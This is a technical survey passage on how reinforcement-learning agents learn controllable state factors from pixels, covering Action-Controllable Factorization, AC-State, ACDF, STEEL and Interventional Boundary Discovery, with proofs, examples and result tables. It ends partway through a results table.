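Action-Controllable Factorization filters out changes the agent didn't cause by comparing each action with doing nothing. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) illustrates this with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp occasionally comes on or changes colour by itself. An agent can still learn what the power switch does by comparing what happens after it presses the switch with what happens when it leaves both switches alone.

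The method relies on sparsity, the assumption that an action usually affects only a few factors while the rest change as they would have done anyway. Let *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) be the probability of observing *x*′ after observation *x* and action *a*, and let *a*₀ be the action of doing nothing. If *a* affects only the factor *s*ⱼ of the true state *s*, then

*T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) / *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*₀) = *T*(*s*′ⱼ | *s*, *a*) / *T*(*s*′ⱼ | *s*, *a*₀).

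All the other factors cancel out of the ratio, and so does the way the state turns into pixels. Suppose the lamp is off, comes on by itself 5% of the time, and comes on 95% of the time after a press of the power switch. Its colour changes 5% of the time in either case. If the lamp comes on and keeps its colour, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.95)/(0.05 × 0.95) = 19. If it comes on and changes colour, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.05), which is also 19 because the colour terms cancel. For the car beside the corridor, the ratio would be 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the agent would get no credit for the car's movement.

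The agent sees only pixels, so an encoder has to learn a set of numbers, the latents, that make the ratio this simple. For each latent, a network scores how likely its next value is, given the action and the current latents. The sum of the scores stands for the probability of the whole next state. Training combines three main tasks:

- An inverse task infers the action from the latents before and after it.
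- A forward task picks out the true next state from a batch of others.
- A ratio task uses one classifier for each action other than *a*₀. The classifier has to recognise the steps that followed its action, and it may use only the difference between the scores for that action and for *a*₀.

Another network estimates how often the data-collecting policy chose each action, so that the classifiers can correct for those frequencies. The model has no decoder. The inverse and forward tasks preserve the information needed to predict what actions do, but a rotated version of the factors would also satisfy them. The ratio task is meant to rule out such rotations.

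### When the factors are identifiable

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the latents match the true factors, apart from their order and an invertible rescaling of each one, under these conditions:

1. The possible states form one connected, continuous space, and the state and the observation determine each other smoothly. This excludes hidden causes such as the traffic light in the corridor example. The encoder must be smooth and invertible as well.
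2. Every factor has at least one action that affects it, and the effect differs enough from what happens under *a*₀.
3. The learned scores match the true probabilities.
4. For each action, the difference between its scores and those of *a*₀ varies with at most one latent.

The proof uses the gradient of the logarithm of the ratio. For an action that affects only *s*ⱼ, the gradient with respect to the factors has one nonzero entry, for *s*ⱼ. By the fourth condition, the gradient with respect to the latents also has one nonzero entry, for some latent *z*ᵢ. The chain rule relates the two gradients through the matrix of derivatives of the latents with respect to the factors, and this relation can hold only if *z*ᵢ depends on *s*ⱼ alone. The same argument pairs every factor with a latent, and because the space is connected, the pairing is the same throughout.

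The theorem depends heavily on its fourth condition, which describes the outcome of training rather than the environment. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that competition between the classifiers produces this sparsity, since sharing a latent would make it harder for two classifiers to tell their actions apart. They do not prove this, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right factors.

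### The test results

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested the method on 32 × 32 pixel images from four small environments. In Grid2D, the agent moves on a plane. In FourRooms, it can also turn, so the direction of a "forward" step depends on which way it is facing. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, and in DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door.

They compared it with three methods. Generalized contrastive learning (GCL) separates factors by learning to distinguish real combinations of data from false ones. Disentanglement via mechanism sparsity (DMS) uses an autoencoder and favours a sparse graph of which actions and earlier factors affect each factor. Markov state abstractions use forward and inverse tasks but are not designed to separate the factors.

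The first number in each cell below is how well each latent predicts its matching factor, averaged over the factors (1 is perfect). The number in brackets is the worst leak, meaning the best prediction any latent gives of a factor other than its own (0 is perfect). Both numbers are averaged over five training runs and corrected for factors that are naturally correlated.

| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
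|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-Controllable Factorization | 0.996 (0.000) | 0.792 (0.014) | 0.635 (0.348) | 0.494 (0.709) |
| GCL | 0.982 (0.002) | 0.151 (0.083) | 0.532 (0.526) | 0.402 (0.457) |
| DMS | 0.632 (0.072) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.215 (0.221) | 0.220 (0.517) |
| Markov state abstractions | 0.521 (0.874) | 0.081 (0.061) | 0.281 (0.313) | 0.128 (0.310) |

The new method has the highest first number in all four environments, but its advantage over GCL is large only in FourRooms. In the other three, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. FourRooms is a good test because the factor that an action changes depends on the agent's orientation. DMS, which assumes one sparse graph for all situations, failed there.

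The method's weakest result is on DoorKey, where its worst leak is larger than that of any other method. At least one latent therefore still carries a lot of information about another factor. The door's position may explain part of the low score. It stays fixed throughout an episode whatever the agent does, so nothing in training favors a separate latent for it.

The comparison with doing nothing is central to the proof, but an ablation on DoorKey provides little evidence that it is what makes the method work in practice. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Without the ratio task, the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.51, and the confidence intervals overlap. Without the forward task, the score fell to 0.20.

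The learned factors did help with planning. In Taxi, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained predictive models on each method's latents and used those models to choose actions. Plans based on the new method's latents earned more reward than plans based on the other three methods' latents, but less than plans based on factors chosen by an expert.

### Factors that always move together

If a rigid rod joins two blocks, every push moves both by the same amount. The encoder could store the two positions, each with a selectivity of 0.5, or it could store one position and the gap between the blocks, with selectivities of 1 and 0. The selectivities for any single action always add up to 1, so the two descriptions score equally on the objective. Without the rod, the agent could move each block alone. Two policies could then each reach a selectivity of 1, but only if the features kept the two positions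 separate.

An agent that measures factors without changing them also needs to measure each one separately to be sure that its representation separates them. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) considers an object with an unknown mass and electric charge. One experiment measures the gravitational force on the object, which depends on its mass, and another measures the force from an electric field, which depends on its charge. If the agent can perform each experiment separately, every representation that meets the paper's minimality conditions separates mass from charge. If it can measure the charge only together with the mass, the representation may instead store the mass and the sum of the two.

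The agent does not need a separate action for every factor. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes BISCUIT, a method that requires each factor to have a distinct pattern of interactions with the agent. As few as ⌊log₂ *n*⌋ + 2 actions can be enough for *n* factors, or five actions for eight factors. BISCUIT is not guaranteed to separate two factors that the agent always affects at the same time.

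Dependencies over time can sometimes provide the missing information. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) show how to use the graph of what affects what to work out which factors may remain mixed. An agent might be able to distinguish a factor by what it later influences, even if no action changes that factor alone.

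### Effects that need many actions

The 2017 experiments considered only single actions. Suppose an agent stands two cells from a lever, walks over and pulls it. The agent's position changes by 2 and the lever's by 1, so comparing the first observation with the last gives the lever a selectivity of only 1/3. Walking back raises this to 1, because only the lever ends up different, but the agent then needs five actions instead of three.

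Thomas and colleagues trained three-step policies, which separated several types of change but missed others. In a longer example, a policy appeared to move the agent down two cells and then flip a switch repeatedly. When a random action moved the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back. This is encouraging, but it is a single example from a four-by-four grid.

Action-Controllable Factorization can handle a long sequence of actions if the last one has an immediate effect. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch the key before it can open the door, but the final action opens the door at once. The method can then compare the result with doing nothing, provided that the data include that moment. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues collected data that covered the possible states and actions, whereas an agent exploring alone might never reach the door with the key. Delayed effects are harder. If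 a button rings a bell ten steps later and nothing visible changes in between, the observation just after the press is the same as if the agent had done nothing, so the method would not learn that the agent controls the bell. In a preprint of the same paper, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) noted that some important variables are not controllable in one step, or at all.

### A tool in the hand

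The taxi and its passenger are a good model for a hand and a tool. The passenger moves only when the taxi carries it, and the taxi can drive without it. A hand moves a hammer while holding it and moves alone after letting go. If the representation stores both positions in the room, moving the hand changes two factors when it holds the hammer and one when it is empty. If the representation stores the hammer's position relative to the hand, moving the hand changes one factor when it holds the hammer and two when it is empty. Neither representation satisfies the fourth condition of the theorem in both situations. The Taxi scores suggest that the method can still partly separate such factors.

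A longer policy could fully separate the hammer from the hand. The agent could carry the hammer across a table, put it down and return its hand to where it started, so that only the hammer's position has changed. The hammer is then a separate factor because the agent can let go of it. If the agent never let go, it would have no evidence that the two are separate, and it might as well treat the hammer as part of its hand.

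Independent control can therefore show which quantities an agent can change separately with its available actions, but not which of them belong to its body. In DoorKey, the controllable factors include the agent's position, the key and whether the door is open, and the method does not mark the agent's position as any more its own than the other factors. Two fingers that always bend together could count as one factor, and a lamp across the room could be a separate factor. Some robots in a later section treat a tool as part of their body, and they need more than independent control to decide where their body ends.

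## Discarding everything the actions cannot affect

The reconstruction term in the selectivity objective makes an encoder keep the whole image, including the parts that the agent cannot change. If a television is playing behind a robot arm, for example, most of the changes in the arm's camera image come from the television and don't help it plan a movement. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called AC-State that keeps what the agent can control and what affects that control, and discards the rest. The paper also offered a proof that AC-State does exactly this under certain conditions, but the proof had a gap, which other researchers found and repaired two years later.

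### The exogenous block model

The proof assumes that the environment is an exogenous block Markov decision process, a model that Yonathan Efroni and colleagues introduced. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the current state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state. In this version, the state has two parts, the control-endogenous state *s* and the exogenous state *e*, and each follows its own rule:

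*T*(*s*′, *e*′ | *s*, *e*, *a*) = *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *T*ₑ(*e*′ | *e*).

The action *a* appears only in the rule for *s*, and *e* does not appear in that rule. The arm and the television therefore cannot affect each other. The rule for *s* is deterministic, so the same action in the same *s* always leads to the same next *s*. The rule for *e* may be random, and *e* may depend on its own values from much earlier, as the frames of a film do.

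The agent receives an observation *x*, such as a camera image, rather than seeing *s* or *e* directly. The word "block" refers to the assumption that each observation can come from only one combination of *s* and *e*, so a good enough encoder could always recover *s* from *x*.

In the corridor from the first section, *s* is the agent's cell and *e* is the car's position. The control-endogenous state can also include things that the agent cannot change. A gate across the corridor that opened and closed on a fixed timetable would belong to *s*, because it would affect where the agent could go.

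### Inferring the first of several actions

AC-State trains its encoder *f* with an inverse model that looks several steps ahead. It takes an observation *x*ₜ, the action *a*ₜ that followed, and the observation *k* steps later, where *k* is a random number from 1 to a maximum *K*. The inverse model receives the encoder's outputs for the two observations, together with *k*, and has to infer the first action. The loss is

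−log P(*a*ₜ | *f*(*x*ₜ), *f*(*x*ₜ₊ₖ), *k*).

If the agent moves at random in the corridor and goes from cell 3 to cell 5 in two steps, its first action must have been "right". If it goes from cell 3 to cell 4 in two steps, it either went right and then stayed or stayed and then went right, so its first action is equally likely to have been "right" or "stay". Knowing the car's position would not improve either prediction, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by storing it.

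The loss doesn't penalize keeping the car's position either. An encoder that copied the entire observation would do just as well, so AC-State also needs an information bottleneck, which limits how much the encoder can pass on. In theory, the method picks the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that reach the lowest loss. In practice, it adds noise to the encoder's output, penalizes the information that gets through, and then rounds the result to the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. Each code stands for one learned state. The agent can build a map and plan routes on it by counting how often each action leads from one code to another.

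The method also places a condition on the policy that collects the data. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that this policy takes action *a*, and let P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *k*) be the probability of reaching *s*′ after *k* steps that begin with *a*. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction is

P(*a* | *x*, *x*′, *k*) = π(*a* | *s*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *k*) / Σ_b π(*b* | *s*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *b*, *k*),

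where the sum runs over all actions *b*. The probabilities of the exogenous state and of the pixels are the same for every action, so they cancel out. This works only if the policy ignores *e*. Otherwise the encoder could store the car's place as a clue to the action, just as the attention mask could settle on the skull in the Atari game. Random actions satisfy the condition automatically. Recordings of people or trained agents often do not, and the next section deals with the confounded distractors that result.

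### Why one step is not enough

Inverse models that compare only successive observations, such as the one Pathak and colleagues used for curiosity, can lose part of what the agent controls. Suppose six places form a ring, numbered 1 to 6, and the agent can step back, stay or step forward. An encoder could give opposite places the same code, with A for places 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6. A forward step then always changes the code from A to B, B to C or C to A, a backward step does the reverse, and staying leaves it unchanged. The inverse model can therefore identify every action, although the encoder no longer distinguishes opposite places. The bottleneck favours this encoder because it uses three codes instead of six.

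The problem appears over two steps. From place 1, the agent can reach place 3 only by stepping forward twice. It can reach place 6 by stepping back and staying, in either order. Both destinations have the code C, so an inverse model given only "from A to C in two steps" has to assign each action a probability of one third. With separate codes, it would assign "forward" a probability of one for place 3 and zero for place 6.

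Lamb and colleagues give this example without the "stay" action, but their version doesn't quite work. Without "stay", every step moves the agent between an odd-numbered place and an even-numbered one, whatever it does. Whether the number is odd or even is therefore exogenous, and the three merged codes hold everything the agent controls. A better example came from their robot.

### A robot arm in front of a television

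The arm moved between nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with virtual walls between some of them. It made about 14,000 random moves over six hours, without any resets, and a camera took a picture after each move. A television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds were behind the arm, and people walked past.

The researchers knew the arm's true position but kept it out of the training. Afterwards, they used it to measure how often a classifier could identify the true position from the learned state. They also used it to measure the dynamics error, which is the difference between the true transition probabilities and those implied by the learned states.

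| Method | Position read correctly | Dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% |
| Forward model that predicts the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |

The one-step inverse model gave the same code to all three positions in the middle row of the grid. The arm apparently could not move sideways within that row, so the model could infer every move up or down without distinguishing the three positions. The code therefore lost information about what the robot controls, which was not the case for the ring without "stay".

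The one-step model discarded the background about as well as AC-State did. Decoders trained to rebuild the camera image from the learned states did about equally badly with both methods, and much better with the other three. In this experiment, then, inferring actions was enough to discard the television, and the longer horizon helped by keeping the arm's position.

### Nine mazes and a house

In another experiment, the image showed nine copies of a four-room maze, each containing an agent. AC-State's actions moved only one agent, and the other eight moved at random. Each maze had 68 positions, so the nine agents could be arranged in 68⁹ ways, or about 3 × 10¹⁶. AC-State recovered the controlled agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 random steps.

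Lamb and colleagues then made exploration harder by having a third of all actions send the agent back to its starting place. The chance of taking 20 random actions in a row without a reset is (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000, and a random agent saw no more than a quarter of the maze. So they had the agent use its learned map while it was still learning. It picked a state it had rarely visited, took one random action, and followed a planned route to that state. The inverse model had to infer only the random action.

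With this strategy, the agent had reached all 68 places by step 18,000, and its final dynamics error was zero. With encoders from three other methods, it reached only 20 to 25 places in 25,000 steps, and its dynamics errors were above 90%. AC-State used 77 to 79 codes for the 68 places, so some places had more than one code, and the bottleneck did not produce the smallest possible encoder. When the researchers allowed it only 50 codes, it explored 81% of the maze and its dynamics error was 25%.

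The last test used Matterport, a simulator built from photographs of real houses. An agent made 20,000 random moves between viewpoints while the camera's elevation changed at random between three levels. The position was control-endogenous and the elevation was exogenous. The researchers scored how well each method ignored the elevation with the formula

1 − (*E* − 33.33)/(100 − 33.33),

where *E* is the percentage of cases in which a classifier could read the elevation from the learned state. The score is 1 if the classifier does no better than a guess among three levels, and 0 if it is always right. AC-State beat an autoencoder, a next-image predictor and a contrastive method on this score, and also on identifying the viewpoint and on using few states. This is weaker evidence than the robot experiment. The comparison did not include a one-step inverse model, and the "action" that AC-State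 had to infer was the viewpoint to which the agent moved next, so the training labels already named places in the house.

### A graph where the proof fails

The proof relies on the diameter *D* of the control-endogenous states, which is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. Lamb and colleagues claimed that looking *D* steps ahead is always enough. Levine, Stone and Zhang disproved this in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) with a graph of four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

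The agent has a real choice only in state *a*. "Left" takes it around a loop of three steps, *a* → *b* → *c* → *a*, and "right" takes it around a loop of two steps, *a* → *d* → *a*. In the other states, both actions do the same thing. The diameter is 3, because the agent needs three steps to get from *d* to *c*. Only journeys that start in *a* can teach the inverse model anything, since the first action makes no difference elsewhere. These are the states that the agent can reach from *a*:

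| Number of steps from *a* | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 1 | *b*, *d* |
| 2 | *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |

Within three steps of *a*, the agent can be in *c* only after two steps and in *d* only after one or three. The inverse model is given the number of steps, so the encoder doesn't have to distinguish *c* from *d*, and the bottleneck can merge them. After four steps, the agent can be in either state. To reach *c* it must first go right (*a* → *d* → *a* → *b* → *c*), and to reach *d* it must first go left (*a* → *b* → *c* → *a* → *d*). The agent therefore controls which one it reaches, but an encoder trained with *K* = 3 may still merge them.

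### How far ahead the model must look

Levine and colleagues define the witness distance of two states as the smallest *k* for which some state leads to both in exactly *k* steps. For *c* and *d* it is 4. They prove that the witness distance is either infinite or at most 2*D*² + *D*.

The proof combines loops. In the four-state graph, the agent can return to *a* in two steps or in three, so it can also return in any larger number of steps, since 4 = 2 + 2, 5 = 2 + 3 and so on. In general, each state has a set of loops in which the shortest has at most *D* + 1 steps and the longest at most 2*D* + 1. If no number greater than 1 divides all their lengths, a theorem attributed to Issai Schur shows that combinations of the loops give every length from *D* × 2*D* = 2*D*² upwards. The agent can then follow the loops for 2*D*² steps and walk to the other state in at most *D* more, or return to where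 it started in the same total number of steps.

For a diameter of 3, the bound is 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 steps. The four-state graph needs only 4, but the bound has to cover the worst case. It can't be reduced by much more than a constant factor. Levine and colleagues construct environments of ever larger diameter in which AC-State fails for every *K* up to about *D*²/2.

### Periodic environments and the forward model

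The witness distance can be infinite if the environment is periodic, meaning that the lengths of all its loops share a factor greater than 1. Suppose the agent starts in a central state and can go left, through *b* and *c* and back to the centre, or right, through *d* and *e* and back. Both loops take three steps, and the agent has no choice outside the centre. The inverse model only needs to distinguish the two loops, because the number of steps determines the agent's position within a loop. AC-State therefore merges *b* with *c*, and *d* with *e*, however large *K* is. The resulting map is useless for planning, because the merged state *bc* sometimes leads to the centre and sometimes back to itself.

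To repair this, Levine and colleagues add a forward model *g* that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. They call the method ACDF, and its loss is

−log P(*a*ₜ | *f*(*x*ₜ), *f*(*x*ₜ₊ₖ), *k*) − log *g*(*f*(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *f*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ),

averaged over the data. If the encoder merges *b* and *c*, the forward model can predict what follows *bc* only half the time. Separate codes make the prediction certain. The forward model doesn't bring the television back into the encoder, because it predicts the next code and not the next image. On its own it would be satisfied by an encoder that gave every observation the same code, and the inverse model prevents that.

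Even with the forward model, the inverse model needs a horizon of four steps in the four-state graph, because *c* and *d* both lead to *a* and merging them leaves the next code perfectly predictable. Levine and colleagues prove that, with both changes and unlimited data covering every possible transition, every encoder that minimises the loss is correct. On the ring without "stay", the forward model allows opposite places to be merged, which is correct because the agent does not control whether its place is odd or even.

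### Testing the repair

Levine and colleagues first used environments with only ten possible observations, so they could check every possible encoder and rule out failures of optimisation. In one with a diameter of 4, AC-State never found a correct encoder with *K* of 6 or less, while ACDF found one in all 50 runs even with *K* = 1. In another, with a diameter of 9, ACDF needed *K* = 13. With 16,000 steps of data, AC-State succeeded in 98% of runs at *K* = 22 but in only 30% at *K* = 30, because an action's effect is harder to estimate many steps later. The bound for this environment is 171 steps, and setting *K* that high would require far more data.

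They also trained neural networks on images, and both methods succeeded in all 20 runs on the nine mazes. The researchers then replaced each maze with a track of 40 states that usually moved the agent forward regardless of its action. At every fifth state, one action made the agent jump by a multiple of ten places, which gave the track a period of ten. A run counted as a success if plans made from the learned map reached at least 98% of 1,000 random goals without the agent looking at the image along the way. ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and reached 97.5% of the goals in the other, while AC-State succeeded in one run.

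ACDF achieved this with *K* = 1. In the trial runs used to choose the settings, it failed every time with *K* = 5 or *K* = 10, although in theory this track requires *K* = 10. The experiment is good evidence for adding the forward model, but it doesn't support looking many steps ahead.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AC-State's failures are edge cases. If the agent can remain in even one state, *K* = *D* is enough, because it can wait there to make two journeys equally long. In the corridor, it can wait by choosing "stay" or walking into a wall. Duplicating some observations in the data, as if the agent had waited, would not give the same benefit. A duplicated image freezes the television as well as the arm, so the television would appear to respond to the agent.

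### More than one correct answer

Even a correct encoder may not separate what the agent controls from everything else in the way a person would. Suppose an agent can flip a lamp's switch or leave it alone, and a warning light beside the lamp turns on or off at every step. The natural control-endogenous state is whether the lamp is on, but another candidate is whether the lamp matches the warning light. Flipping the switch leaves this second state unchanged, because the lamp and the light both change, and leaving the switch alone reverses it. Both states have two values and change deterministically with the action, so they meet the definition equally well.

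Levine and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure and conclude that the control-endogenous state is not always unique. An encoder that outputs whether the lamp matches the light would support perfect planning, but its output would depend on something the agent cannot affect. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learned boundary works for control, but not that it separates the lamp from the light.

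### Learning from a single run

The proofs for AC-State and ACDF do not establish how much data an agent needs. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gives a guarantee on this amount for an agent that learns from one continuous run with no resets. Its algorithm, STEEL, does not use an inverse model.

The agent repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Because *s* changes deterministically, the agent must eventually cycle through the same states. It can then collect many observations of one state, waiting between them until the background has changed. To check whether two sets of observations come from the same state, STEEL trains a classifier to tell them apart, and treats them as coming from the same state if no classifier can. It then picks a new sequence that is certain to leave the known part of the map, and continues until it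 has found every transition.

STEEL assumes that *s* is finite and deterministic and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The designer must supply an upper limit *N* on the number of states and an upper limit *t* on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the background's condition to stop depending on its earlier condition. The designer must also supply a set *F* of possible classifiers that includes a perfect one for each state, and a training procedure that finds a perfect classifier for the data whenever *F* contains one. Unlike the earlier methods, STEEL doesn't require the observation to reveal *e*. For example, the agent could switch off a television whose programme continues unseen.

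Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, STEEL finds the right number of states and all the transitions between them. It also learns an encoder that identifies each state with an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. If |*S*| is the number of control-endogenous states, |*A*| the number of actions and |*F*| the number of classifiers, the number of steps grows no faster than

*N* *D* |*S*|² |*A*| log(|*F*|/δ) + |*S*| |*A*| *t* log(*N*|*F*|/δ) + (|*S*|² *D* + |*S*| *t*) log(|*F*|/δ)/ε,

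apart from constant and further logarithmic factors. The number of possible backgrounds does not appear in this formula. A more varied television programme costs nothing extra unless it also takes longer to mix or requires a larger set of classifiers.

In practice, achieving the guarantee takes many steps. STEEL succeeded in all 20 test runs on the nine mazes with a fixed set-up, but each run took about 41 million steps. Levine and colleagues put the earlier methods at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps on the same task. Part of the difference comes from the conservative sample sizes that the proof requires. The earlier methods also used a neural network whose design favoured attending to one maze at a time. STEEL does better where random exploration almost never succeeds. In a "combination lock" with 40 states, one wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and a random agent has about a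 1 in 10¹² chance of getting through on a single attempt. STEEL learned the lock in about 8 million steps.

### Where the assumptions fail

Many ordinary environments violate the assumption that *s* is deterministic. A gripper sometimes slips, and in some of Choi and colleagues' runs, the Atari simulator repeated the previous action at random. Lamb and colleagues note that AC-State can still run in such environments, but part of the proof no longer holds. STEEL is more fragile because even rare deviations from determinism can make it fail.

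The strict separation between *s* and *e* works for a television behind the robot's arm, but not for a person who wanders past and sometimes blocks the arm. The person can't be part of *e*, because they affect what the robot can do. They can't be part of *s* either, because *s* must be deterministic and nobody can predict exactly where they will walk.

The number of states also grows quickly. An arm with ten joints and ten positions for each has 10¹⁰ states, and real joints move continuously. Irreversible changes break the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. A robot that smashes a cup can't return to the state in which the cup was whole. Levine and colleagues argue that no algorithm could give their kind of guarantee without this requirement, because the agent may never see what it missed in a single run.

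A single camera image often doesn't show the whole state either. Two rooms may look identical, or a cup may be hidden behind the arm. Lili Wu and colleagues extended AC-State to use a short history of observations instead, but without a guarantee on how much data the method needs.

Finally, an agent may need information about things its actions do not affect. If a robot has to fetch the red block rather than the blue one, AC-State would keep the blocks' positions and weights but could discard their colours, even though colour determines the reward.

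## Telling what actions cause from what merely accompanies them

The proof for AC-State requires the policy that collects the data to ignore the exogenous state, and recordings of people often break this condition. For example, a person steering a delivery robot by remote control may slow it down whenever the corridor gets crowded, which is also when the robot's microphone picks up more noise. The crowd is a confounder, like the traffic light in the first section, and the noise is a confounded distractor, an observation that varies with the actions only because of a confounder.

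*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a method for filtering out such distractors, called Interventional Boundary Discovery. The agent acts at random for a while, and a statistical test then picks out the observations that behave differently as a result. The paper is a preprint, and all its experiments are simulations.

### The causal sphere of influence

Liu and colleagues define an agent's causal sphere of influence as the set of observed quantities that its actions can change. They treat the observation *o* as a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the action *a* as another list. The number *o*ᵢ belongs to the sphere if, for some part *a*ⱼ of the action, some value *u* and some delay *h* of at least one step,

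P(*o*ᵢ at time *t* + *h* | do(*a*ⱼ at time *t* = *u*)) ≠ P(*o*ᵢ at time *t* + *h*).

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(*a*ⱼ = *u*) means an intervention that sets the action to *u*. An ordinary conditional probability would instead describe the moments when the action happened to be *u*. The corridor is louder when the operator slows the robot, but slowing the robot at random times would not make it louder, so the noise is outside the sphere. Empowerment, covered in a later section, expresses an agent's influence as a single total, while the sphere lists the quantities the agent can influence.

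This definition can miss a quantity that the agent's actions affect. Suppose an agent can flip a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. After a flip, the probability that the lamp is on is still one half, so the lamp falls outside the sphere even though the agent controls it. Liu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that every causal path changes some probability. They can then treat the definition as equivalent to the existence of a causal path from some action to the quantity. Their algorithm could still detect the lamp, because it measures how much a quantity changes over time.

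### A distractor that shares more bits than the effect

The paper gives a small model in which passive data mislead. In terms of the robot, let *C* be the size of the crowd relative to its average, with a standard deviation of 1. The operator's braking *a*, the robot's slowing one step later *s*′ and the microphone noise *d* are

*a* = *C* + ξ,  *s*′ = β*a* + η,  *d* = *C* + ε,

where ξ, η and ε are independent random errors, and all the quantities are normally distributed. Liu and colleagues leave the numbers open. Suppose that β = 1, that ξ and ε have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the floor is slippery, so η has a standard deviation of 1.

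Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ, it is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The noise and the braking each have a variance of 1.01 and a covariance of 1, so ρ = 1/1.01 = 0.99 and they share about 2.83 bits. For the braking and the slowing, ρ² = 1.01/2.01 = 0.50, and they share about 0.50 bits. Suppose now that someone draws the braking at random from a normal distribution with the same variance:

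| Quantity | Bits shared with the braking in the recordings | Bits shared after randomising the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone noise | 2.83 | 0 |
| Robot's slowing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A method that ranks observations by their mutual information with the robot's actions in the recordings would rank the noise above the robot's own movement. Collecting more recordings would only make the figure of 2.83 more precise. Comparing the braking with the next noise reading helps if crowds come and go quickly. But if the crowd's size has a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, the braking and the next reading still share about 1.56 bits of mutual information.

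### From random actions to a mask

Interventional Boundary Discovery works as follows, with the paper's default settings:

1. The agent makes 80 baseline runs of 200 steps each. It follows a probe policy, which is a fixed rule that makes the actions swing back and forth and react slightly to the observations. This policy needs no training.
2. The agent makes another 80 runs from the same range of starting states. This time, it draws every action at random, with equal probability, from all the possible actions.
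3. For each run and each number in the observation, the algorithm computes the average absolute change over intervals of 1, 5 and 10 steps. The longer intervals can reveal effects that take time to appear.
4. For each number and interval, a Welch t-test compares the 80 baseline averages with the 80 random-action averages. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of run do not really differ.
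5. The algorithm corrects the p-values for the large number of tests.
6. The result is a mask with a 1 for each number that passes and a 0 for each number that fails. Multiplying the observation by the mask sets the rejected numbers to zero.

The microphone noise would fail this test, however closely it follows the operator's braking, because it is equally loud on average in both kinds of run. The test also requires the baseline policy to differ from the random one. If both drew their actions in the same way, even the robot's own speed would behave alike in both kinds of run, and the mask would be nearly empty.

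Step 5 needs a correction because an observation may contain many distractors, and among 100 of them, about five would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The algorithm first combines the three intervals by multiplying the smallest of their p-values by three (a Bonferroni correction). If a joint angle has p-values of 0.2, 0.03 and 0.0005, its combined value is 0.0015. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the combined values from smallest to largest and compares the *r*-th value with 0.05 × *r*/*d*, where *d* is the total number of values. It keeps everything up to the last value that falls below its threshold. If there are 106 numbers and six pass, the threshold for the sixth is 0.0028, so the joint angle is kept. The procedure aims to keep the expected proportion of distractors among the selected numbers at 5% or less.

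Bellemare and colleagues also change only the action and look for differences, but they have to reload the exact same moment of a game. Liu and colleagues compare averages over many runs, so their agent only needs to restart from similar situations. Its two sets of runs take 32,000 steps in total, and it uses the resulting mask for the rest of its training.

### Results in twelve settings

Liu and colleagues used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. Each task provides 5 to 24 genuine sensor readings. They added 6 distractors in the easy condition, 50 in the medium and 100 in the hard. Some distractors fluctuated independently, some resembled genuine readings in scale and rhythm, and some drifted over the course of an episode, as rewards often do.

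SAC, a standard learning algorithm, then trained for 300,000 steps on one of several versions of the observation. The full version includes every distractor, and the oracle version contains only the genuine readings. The conditional selector uses a forward model to estimate how much knowing the action improves the prediction of each number in the observation. Unlike the new method, it was given how many readings to select. Each figure below is the average total reward per episode over five training runs.

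| Task (genuine readings) | Distractors | Full observation | Conditional selector | Interventional Boundary Discovery | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk (24) | 6 | 857 | 884 | 854 | 785 |
| walker_walk | 50 | 902 | 220 | 792 | 785 |
| walker_walk | 100 | 414 | 81 | 842 | 785 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 6 | 508 | 270 | 429 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 50 | 113 | 70 | 479 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 100 | 63 | 62 | 436 | 472 |
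| reacher_hard (6) | 6 | 748 | 476 | 939 | 925 |
| reacher_hard | 50 | 12 | 7 | 929 | 925 |
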